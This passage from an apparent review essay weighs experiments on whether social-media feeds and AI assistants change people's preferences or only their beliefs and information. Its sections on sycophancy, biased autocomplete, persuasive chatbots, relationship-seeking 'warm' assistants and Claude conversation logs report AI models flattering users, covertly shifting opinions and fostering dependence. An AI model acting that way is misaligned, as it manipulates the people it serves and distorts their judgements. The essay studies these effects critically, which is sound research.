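Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and some of them began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had presumably already followed such accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts after switching it off.

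The explanation fits the data, but the people who had to switch on the algorithmic feed also differed from the other users. They had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which isn't X's default, and they were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

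None of the three opinions in the table measures only what people want. Someone who reads many posts about crime may give it a higher priority because he thinks there is more of it, while caring about safety as much as before. Views on the Trump investigations depend partly on what people believe the prosecutors did. The effects were concentrated among Republicans and independents, which suggests that the feed mostly persuaded people who already leaned that way.

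### Why other platforms showed no effect

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this greatly changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Related experiments, including one that changed how many posts people saw from like-minded sources, found no effect either. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research on YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Recommendations could still change attitudes without narrowing what people see.

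These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons.

| Experiment | Changed feed | Comparison feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological | Usual algorithmic | None detected |
| X, 2023, switching off | Chronological | Usual algorithmic | None detected |
| X, 2023, switching on | Algorithmic | Usual chronological | More conservative on several issues, no change in party feeling |
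| X, 2024 | Algorithmic, with hostile posts moved down or added | Usual algorithmic | About 2 points in party feeling |
| Indian video platform | Random posts | Usual personalised | None detected |

The Meta experiment tested the same thing as switching off X's algorithm and had the same result. In both, people had already spent time with an algorithm and kept the accounts they had followed then. Kalra similarly criticises the Meta experiments because a chronological feed still reflects earlier choices about whom to follow. If so, removing those accounts as well should have a larger effect. This is roughly what happened in 2018, when researchers had people deactivate Facebook and found that it reduced political polarisation. In a repeat during the 2020 election, the effect on support for Trump fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

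One week of reordered posts on X changed people's feelings about political parties, whereas seven weeks of X's ordinary algorithm did not, so duration explains little of the difference. The content of the change probably matters more. In the one-week experiment, Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. The ordinary algorithm changed the feed less, making a post about 3 percentage points more likely to be conservative.

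Results also depend on which outcome an experiment measures. People have usually held their party identity for years, but many had no firm view on the Trump investigations in the summer of 2023. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take far longer to change than the few weeks an experiment lasts. This resembles the finding that choosing something changes people's preferences most when those preferences are weak.

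Results may also differ between platforms. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, and X's algorithm favoured one side. On a platform that promoted both sides equally, opposite changes could cancel out in the average. X's owner can change the algorithm at any time, so the results for 2023 may not describe X today.

### Lasting effects and equal information

When an effect continues after an experiment ends, the cause may be a change in the user or something the recommender learned during the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week-long campaign in 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. To get people to go to bed, the platform gave a randomly chosen tenth of users a better chance, between 1 and 5 a.m., of seeing a short video in which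 a celebrity told them to sleep. The boost stopped once a user had received one such video.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% that week. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. From these figures alone, a researcher might conclude that the videos gave people a lasting taste for using their phones late at night.

Luo and colleagues think the change was mainly in the recommender. It used people's reactions to the celebrity videos to infer more about what they liked, and showed them more games, anime and sport. The categories it promoted most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender did not select, gained no viewers. However, in almost every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender choosing better videos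 within each category, but concede that the celebrities may have made people fonder of the platform in general. Freezing the recommender for half of the users when the campaign ended would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The effects on X raise the same problem. People who switched the algorithm on kept following conservative activists, so their new opinions could have lasted because the posts kept coming. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from people who switched the algorithm off, but they tracked nobody who switched it on and then off again. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about the parties only one day after the reordering of posts stopped. The change in those feelings was still detectable by then, but the anger and sadness that hostile posts had caused during scrolling were not. No experiment described here shows that a feed changed what someone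 wanted and that the change lasted for weeks after the altered content was gone.

There is better evidence that effects carry over to other settings. MovieLens users had to go elsewhere to watch the films it recommended, and both experiments on X measured attitudes in surveys outside the feed. This rules out the simplest salience explanation, that people were only responding to what the platform was showing them at the time. But people give up nothing when they answer a survey. It would be more convincing if those who had grown colder towards the other party also turned down a well-paid task because it meant working with one of its supporters.

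None of the experiments fully meets the condition of equal information. Those with false ratings come closest, because everyone heard the same song or watched the same show and only the predicted rating differed, but they are also the experiments in which anchoring is the most likely explanation. Aridor and colleagues measured beliefs, a large improvement on using viewing records alone, and found that beliefs explained much of what people watched. The political experiments changed what people read, so the groups had different information by design.

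A political experiment could better separate changes in preferences from changes in information by showing two groups different versions of the same posts, one angry and one neutral. Both versions would include the same events and quotations. Researchers would measure what each group believed about the opposing party and how warmly they felt towards it, then measure warmth again a month after everyone had returned to a normal feed. If people with the same beliefs still differed in warmth between the two groups, the tone of the posts would have changed more than their information.

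## Experiments with AI assistants

Researchers have randomly assigned people to read an AI-written summary, to write a paragraph with an AI's help, or to talk to a chatbot every day for a month. The short experiments mostly measure people's opinions within minutes of using the AI. The longer ones also measure how much people want the assistant. Wanting the assistant is closer to a preference than an opinion is, but people's answers also depend on what they have learned about it.

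### Reading a summary

A chatbot's account of a historical event can be accurate and still lean one way, because the chatbot has to leave out some facts. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether this slant affects readers' opinions. They recruited 1,912 people who resembled the American population and gave them summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions, all factually accurate. Readers answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

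| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had a small effect, about half that of the deliberately liberal ones, and Shu and colleagues couldn't detect it among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Every participant read a summary, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o moved its readers to the left or Wikipedia moved its readers to the right.

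The summaries were all accurate, but they may still have given readers different information. If one account of the strike focused on the workers' grievances and another on the disruption to the city, their readers would form different beliefs about what strikes are like. They could then disagree about strikes even if both groups cared equally about fair wages and public order.

Shu and colleagues measured opinions straight after the reading and did not follow up. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the experiment, describes the effects as modest but suggests that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants read two summaries in one sitting. The effects of repeated reading might instead level off once readers have met the main arguments.

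AI summaries now also appear above ordinary search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock results pages on four publicly debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms, while the control pages had none. People who saw a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and support for policies.

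Intentions depend on beliefs just as attitudes do, and the control group had less to read, so new information could explain the whole effect.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that favoured that side, and afterwards they were also more likely to say they held that view.

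Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a larger study in Science Advances in March 2026. The two experiments involved more than 2,500 people and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, covered issues such as standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that in the second experiment, which covered four topics, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

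Williams-Ceci and her colleagues also showed some people the assistant's arguments as static text. Rahman and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the static text moved attitudes less than the interactive suggestions did. If the arguments alone were responsible, both formats should have had about the same effect, provided people read them with equal care.

People given the list may have read it less closely, since they could skim it, whereas a writer has to look at each suggestion to decide whether to accept it. If so, the interactive version was simply better at delivering information. People may also come to believe what they have written, which psychologists call "saying is believing". But Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so copying the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation. Many of these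 people had presumably rejected the suggestions because they disagreed, so they should have been the hardest to persuade. Salience may also have played a part, if the suggestions brought certain considerations to mind just as people were working out what to say.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says she was surprised that neither measure reduced the shift. Learning that an assistant is biased gives people a reason to distrust its information but doesn't refute its arguments, so this result isn't strong evidence against the transmission account. Someone reminded that courts sometimes convict innocent people has a reason to oppose the death penalty, even if the reminder came from a biased source. Researchers could learn more by giving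 people false claims, correcting those specific claims, and checking whether any of the shift remained.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that each writer was at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

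Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI response that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the human verdict against them. In the second, 800 people had eight rounds of conversation about a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

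| | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These figures compare the sycophantic model with the other one, so they don't show how either compares with no advice. In the imagined conflicts, some of the two-point difference may have come from people who read that they were wrong and accepted it.

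A change in beliefs could account for both columns. If a man apologises whenever he thinks he is at fault, and a chatbot persuades him that he isn't, he won't apologise, even though he values the friendship as much as before. But he might also have come to care less about his friend. Researchers could look for this second change by comparing people who feel equally in the right after talking to the two models. If those who talked to the sycophantic one were still less willing to apologise, their sense of being right wouldn't fully explain the difference.

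Salience may also have contributed. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Someone who has spent eight rounds discussing only their own feelings may not be thinking about the other person's when they answer the questions.

People also rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated training a chatbot on its users' ratings, it learned to give harmful answers even if only a few users rewarded them. Cheng and colleagues found that people on average reward a milder fault, unearned approval, so a company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would probably make it more sycophantic.

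### Thinking through a dilemma

The assistants in these experiments favoured a position or a person. In their experiment on writing advice, Rahman and colleagues instead told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a neutral "thinking partner". The conversations still shifted people's answers on the values questionnaire towards personal focus, the researchers' term for giving more weight to achievement, power and independence relative to security, tradition and concern for others. Compared with the control group, the shift ranged from 0.37 standard deviations with Gemini to 0.51 with ChatGPT.

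Nearly all of it came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Concern for others fell noticeably only in the adjusted scores, because people's average rating had risen.

The control group did the same tasks and read a fixed AI-written text under the same "thinking partner" label, so the shift can't have come just from the tasks or from reading AI-written text. But participants who talked to a model spent about 3.7 minutes longer on this part of the session. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of thinking for longer.

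It is also unclear why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models reflect the values of Western, educated and relatively individualistic societies. This fits other research on what the models write, but the experiment doesn't test it. Or perhaps talking to anyone about a stranger's dilemma draws attention to what the stranger could gain. A third group that discussed the dilemma with a human partner, under the same instructions, would help settle this.

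People borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation with the model. Their advice had more in common with what the model had told them than with what it had told someone else about the same dilemma. However, the values of those who borrowed more did not shift more, so borrowing doesn't seem to have caused the shift.

The gap between the groups had almost closed by the next dilemma. About a third of it closed because the readers drifted towards personal focus, and the rest because the talkers moved back. The talkers may therefore have kept a little of their shift, but no more than the readers had shifted without having the conversation.

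A shift that disappears within minutes looks more like a change in which values come to mind than a change in how people rank them. It could still matter a lot to someone who makes a decision during those minutes. For example, a man who accepts a job offer right after discussing it with an assistant will have to live with that decision after his priorities return to normal.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

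Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a much longer-lasting effect when a chatbot tried to change people's minds. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

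| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that the participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

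In this design, however, regression to the mean can look like persuasion. Suppose that a woman's rating of a teacher who hits a pupil with a ruler varies between 4 and 6 depending on her mood. If she answers 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, but her next rating will probably be lower anyway, so she will seem to have followed the chatbot. The same problem arises in reverse if she answers 4 and the chatbot argues for strictness.

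The neutral conversations don't rule out regression to the mean, because they include acts that people first rated high as well as acts they first rated low, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded regression to the mean. A direct check would be to split the neutral conversations by first rating in the same way and look for those falls and rises. Randomly assigning the chatbot's direction would avoid the problem.

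Teng and colleagues emphasise that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the growth was small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, regression to the mean explains it at least as well as persuasion does. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago and stay close to it, but they will have forgotten it two weeks later. Persuasion also usually fades. Teng and colleagues cite research in which people who conformed to others' opinions stopped doing so within about three days.

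Even if the whole effect is real, it doesn't contradict the result of Rahman and colleagues. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same eight acts each time, so participants could use an argument they remembered about a particular manager or teacher. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma, where the earlier conversation was of little use. The effect of an argument about one case can easily last longer than a general change in priorities.

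It is also doubtful that the experiment measured values, despite its title. A participant might rate the manager less harshly because the chatbot pointed out that he may have had no other candidate, but that would be a change in beliefs about the case, not in values. If participants had come to care less about favouritism, they would probably have wanted lighter punishment for it, yet their ratings of how much punishment each person deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues reply that they had instructed the chatbot to target only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement.

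### A month of daily conversations

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would choose to talk to a chatbot, a person or both about personal issues. With OpenAI's help, they had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants stated their preference on the first and last days. The final analysis included 981 people.

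| Daily topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group is a good control for familiarity. Its members used the same chatbot every day and answered the same surveys, but they were no more eager to tell it about their problems at the end than at the start, so what people talked about must have mattered.

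The groups differed at the start more than one would expect from random assignment, with 31.6% choosing AI in one and 20.2% in another. Dropout may partly explain this. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than two in five were in the final analysis, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily tasks. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group, that would explain its high starting figure. Dropout could also exaggerate the rise if people left because the conversations were putting them off. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting figures, but this can't recover the answers of people who left.

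### A new preference or a corrected belief

People in the personal group may have come to want something new, or they may have learned that a chatbot was better than they expected at giving them something they already wanted. Shi and colleagues did not measure beliefs in the 28-day study, but they did in two shorter experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis.

Before a five-minute conversation about a recent emotional experience, these people rated how much emotional support, freedom from judgement, advice and confidentiality they expected from an AI and from a human stranger, on scales from 1 to 7. They then said which partner they would prefer, and the researchers randomly assigned them one or the other. After the conversation, they rated the partner they had talked to and chose a partner for next time.

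Expectations were closely related to the first choice. People who preferred a human expected 2.24 points more emotional support from a human than from an AI. People who preferred an AI expected about the same support from both, but thought a human would be much more judgemental.

The conversation changed these beliefs considerably. People who talked to an AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than before, and its freedom from judgement 0.52 points higher. Those who had wanted a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as those who had preferred an AI had rated it at the start. If they wanted support as much as before but now thought an AI could provide it, some would choose an AI next time without any change in their underlying goals.

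Next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on what people happen to have experienced. But most of this gap came from the conversations with humans, as a comparison with people's first choices shows:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time |
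|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The comparison is rough because the first question was about another participant and the second was about "a human stranger". Still, it suggests that meeting a sympathetic stranger turned more people away from AI than meeting a sympathetic AI attracted. A change in beliefs may explain this. People who talked to a human rated humans 1.23 points less judgemental than before, the largest change among the belief measures. They had expected a stranger to judge them, and the stranger didn't. The conversation corrected that belief, so the transmission account is a good explanation of the five-minute experiments.

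The belief measures have limits. People rated only the partner they had talked to, so the researchers don't know what they ended up believing about the alternative. Some questions also asked people to predict their own feelings, such as whether they would "feel heard and validated". A higher rating on these questions could reflect a change in taste, such as coming to find a chatbot's sympathy comforting, rather than a change in belief. A change in taste seems unlikely in five minutes but more plausible over a month.

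One detail of the 28-day study also favours learning. Emotional support made up about 43% of conversations in the personal group and about 10% in the group that chose its own topics, yet the share choosing AI rose almost as much in the second group (9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.6). A person needs only a few good conversations to discover that a chatbot can be sympathetic. If repetition had instead made the chatbot rewarding in itself, like the cue in Rigoli and Lennon's experiment with rats, four times as many such conversations should have had a clearly larger effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few people may account for most of the emotional conversations in the second group.

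The share choosing a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, which is harder to interpret. Participants could pick both options, so someone who had only learned that chatbots are sympathetic could have added the chatbot and kept the person, but some apparently dropped the person. They may have come to value human company less for this purpose, or they may have read the question as asking for their first choice and now ranked the chatbot first.

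Researchers could easily test the two explanations by giving the non-personal group one personal conversation on day 28 before asking the question. If that single conversation raised the share choosing AI as much as a month of personal conversations did, the month would have added little beyond information. If it didn't, something besides information must have built up over the month. Shi and colleagues last asked the question on day 28, so asking everyone again some weeks later would show whether the change lasts. They also measured only what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in daily life.

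### Assistants that seek a relationship

Corrected beliefs are a less convincing explanation for some of the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered an AI model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

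Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", their drive to seek it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want a drug more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues report a mild version of this. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had got used to the cold ones. Yet people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, on average over the month, and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

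As the weeks went on, people grew more attached to the warm assistant but found it less engaging and felt less understood by it. If they had simply discovered that it was better than they expected, their ratings should have risen along with their attachment. They also rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and four weeks of use brought no detectable improvement in their mental or social wellbeing. This resembles the result with the rats, but Kirk's participants still enjoyed the conversations, just less than before.

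The topic mattered here too. Kirk and colleagues assigned some people to discuss emotional matters with the assistant and others to discuss British politics. The emotional group relied more on the assistant, for example by acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The difference grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, even though people found the emotional conversations less and less helpful.

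The evidence that people developed a new want is still incomplete. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month with every version of the assistant, and only slightly faster with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so they may have been sad that a routine was ending even if their desire for it had not grown each week.

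Changes in belief could also have contributed to people's attachment. People came to see the warm versions as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and a month of use shifted their views on whether AI can be conscious. A woman who has always cared about her friends' feelings, and now suspects that a chatbot has feelings, has a new reason to be sad about leaving it. Her attachment would then depend partly on that belief and might weaken if she changed her mind.

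## Records of real use: conversation logs, speech and writing

The longest experiments with AI assistants lasted about a month, while chat logs, podcasts and published papers cover years. These records show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. They also include enough people to reveal things that happen once in a thousand conversations, which an experiment with 1,000 participants could easily miss.

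Conversation logs lack a comparison group. If a man asks a chatbot more and more questions about his marriage, he may have come to depend on the chatbot, or his marriage may be getting worse. A log also contains only what he typed, so researchers have to infer what he wants, just as they do with viewing records.

### What people ask Claude to judge

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that could lead a person to form inaccurate beliefs, or to make value judgements or take actions that don't fit her own values.

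Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might instead pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come before nature, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might submit a public comment it drafted that doesn't express her position, which would distort her action.

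Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion. A small model first removed conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. For value judgements, the rating is mild if a user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right, moderate if she regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and severe if she systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

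| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In tests, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard for rare events. Moderate value-judgement cases were ten times as common as severe ones, so if Opus 4.5 rated one in eleven moderate conversations a level too high, those mistakes could account for every severe case. Rates also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

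Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation.

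But the reasons people give feedback may also have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings in one month concern risky conversations and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7% with no increase in risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

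In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were below average when a user seemed to have acted on Claude's words, or adopted its value judgement, against her own values. They stayed above average when she seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false. A company that trained an assistant directly on such ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. They also tested a standard preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't increase or reduce the behaviour much.

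### Why a log can't show that a value changed

Value judgements are the category most relevant to whether AI shapes preferences. A distorted belief changes what a person expects to happen, and a distorted action can leave beliefs and wants unchanged. Anthropic's example of a distorted value judgement is someone deciding whether to quit a job who starts to weigh title or pay above the creative fulfilment he actually values. If this shift lasted, it would look like a change in his reward function.

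The ratings, however, measure who makes the judgement, not whether anyone's values changed. A woman who asks Claude forty times whether her boyfriend's behaviour is acceptable may still want what she wanted before. Many of the judgements are also partly factual. The most common kind was a verdict on someone's character. A woman who hears that her boyfriend is "manipulative" may leave him because she now believes something different about him, without changing her view of how partners should treat each other. Sharma and colleagues accept that such verdicts can be classed as either factual claims or value judgements.

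The definition also leaves out the most thorough kind of change, which is a change in the values themselves. Under this definition, a value judgement is distorted if it departs from the person's values. If Claude permanently persuaded the man with the job to care more about pay, his judgements would fit his new values and would no longer count as distorted.

The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' search for distortion that had actually happened. They found signs of it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. A few value-judgement cases did turn up among conversations that users had rated, but that sample over-represents striking ones. The main sign was regret, which is better evidence that a person's old values survived than that they changed, since someone who had come to care more about pay wouldn't regret choosing it. The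 researchers also warn that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none, because people can lose touch with their values without noticing, or regret something and never tell Claude.

They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user's judgements drifted over months. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows users across conversations and reports path dependence in their opening messages. But how someone words a request is a habit in using a tool, and the logs contain no explicit feedback on whether the user liked the answer.

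### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

Speech lets researchers look for an AI system's influence on people when they aren't using it. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than people did. When "delve" becomes more common in writing, people may be pasting in ChatGPT's text, but in an unscripted conversation the speaker has to come up with the word herself.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and selected 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation. The latest version of their study covers January 2017 to April 2026. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had its models edit human-written texts and compared how often each word appeared before and after.

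Since word use changes anyway, the researchers had to estimate how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the frequency of "delve" in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Suppose "delve" occurred in 2% of episodes before the release, and two comparison words occurred in 3% and 0.5%. Weighting the comparison words by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same 2%, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. If the comparison words later rise to 3.1% and 0.6%, the same weights predict 2.1% for "delve". If podcasters then say "delve" in 3% of episodes, its use is 43% above the prediction.

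Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common than predicted in science and technology podcasts (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% more common than predicted in education and business podcasts and 9% more common in a general sample, but 7% less common than predicted in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but the change was clear for only 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8.

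Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise. This makes a slow drift in the language an unlikely explanation. New subject matter can't easily explain the rise either. "Prompt" became more common too, but "boast" and "meticulous", unlike "prompt", have no special connection with AI.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts, but left its cause open. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, while 87 synonyms split almost evenly between rises and falls. Comparing words with their synonyms can exaggerate AI's effect, because if ChatGPT leads people to say "delve" instead of "explore", it also makes "explore" rarer. Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms from their mix of comparison words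 for this reason.

They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot in an experiment. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot used one, chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice for a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that a similar change happened on a large scale and lasted longer.

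Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the prediction in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then the word was notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. People may have avoided it so they wouldn't sound like a chatbot, or they may just have come across it less often. Other words that AI models favoured, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than predicted.

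### Whether writing is becoming more alike

AI suggestions can change what people write without changing what they prefer. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. An Indian writer who accepts a suggestion may have come to prefer it, or she may have found it good enough and quicker than typing her own sentence.

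Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI can change a text's argument even when the writer asks for only minor edits. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three AI models revise the essays. The models made large changes that mostly went in the same direction, even when the instructions allowed only minimal edits, whereas the students' own revisions had been small and had gone in many directions. One student had written that the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison and deleted "perhaps".

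Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use an AI model. Essays by those who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion might have been more willing to let it write the essay. The heavy users were also more likely to say the result was less creative and not in their own voice. If the model had changed their taste in writing to match its output, they should have been happier with the text.

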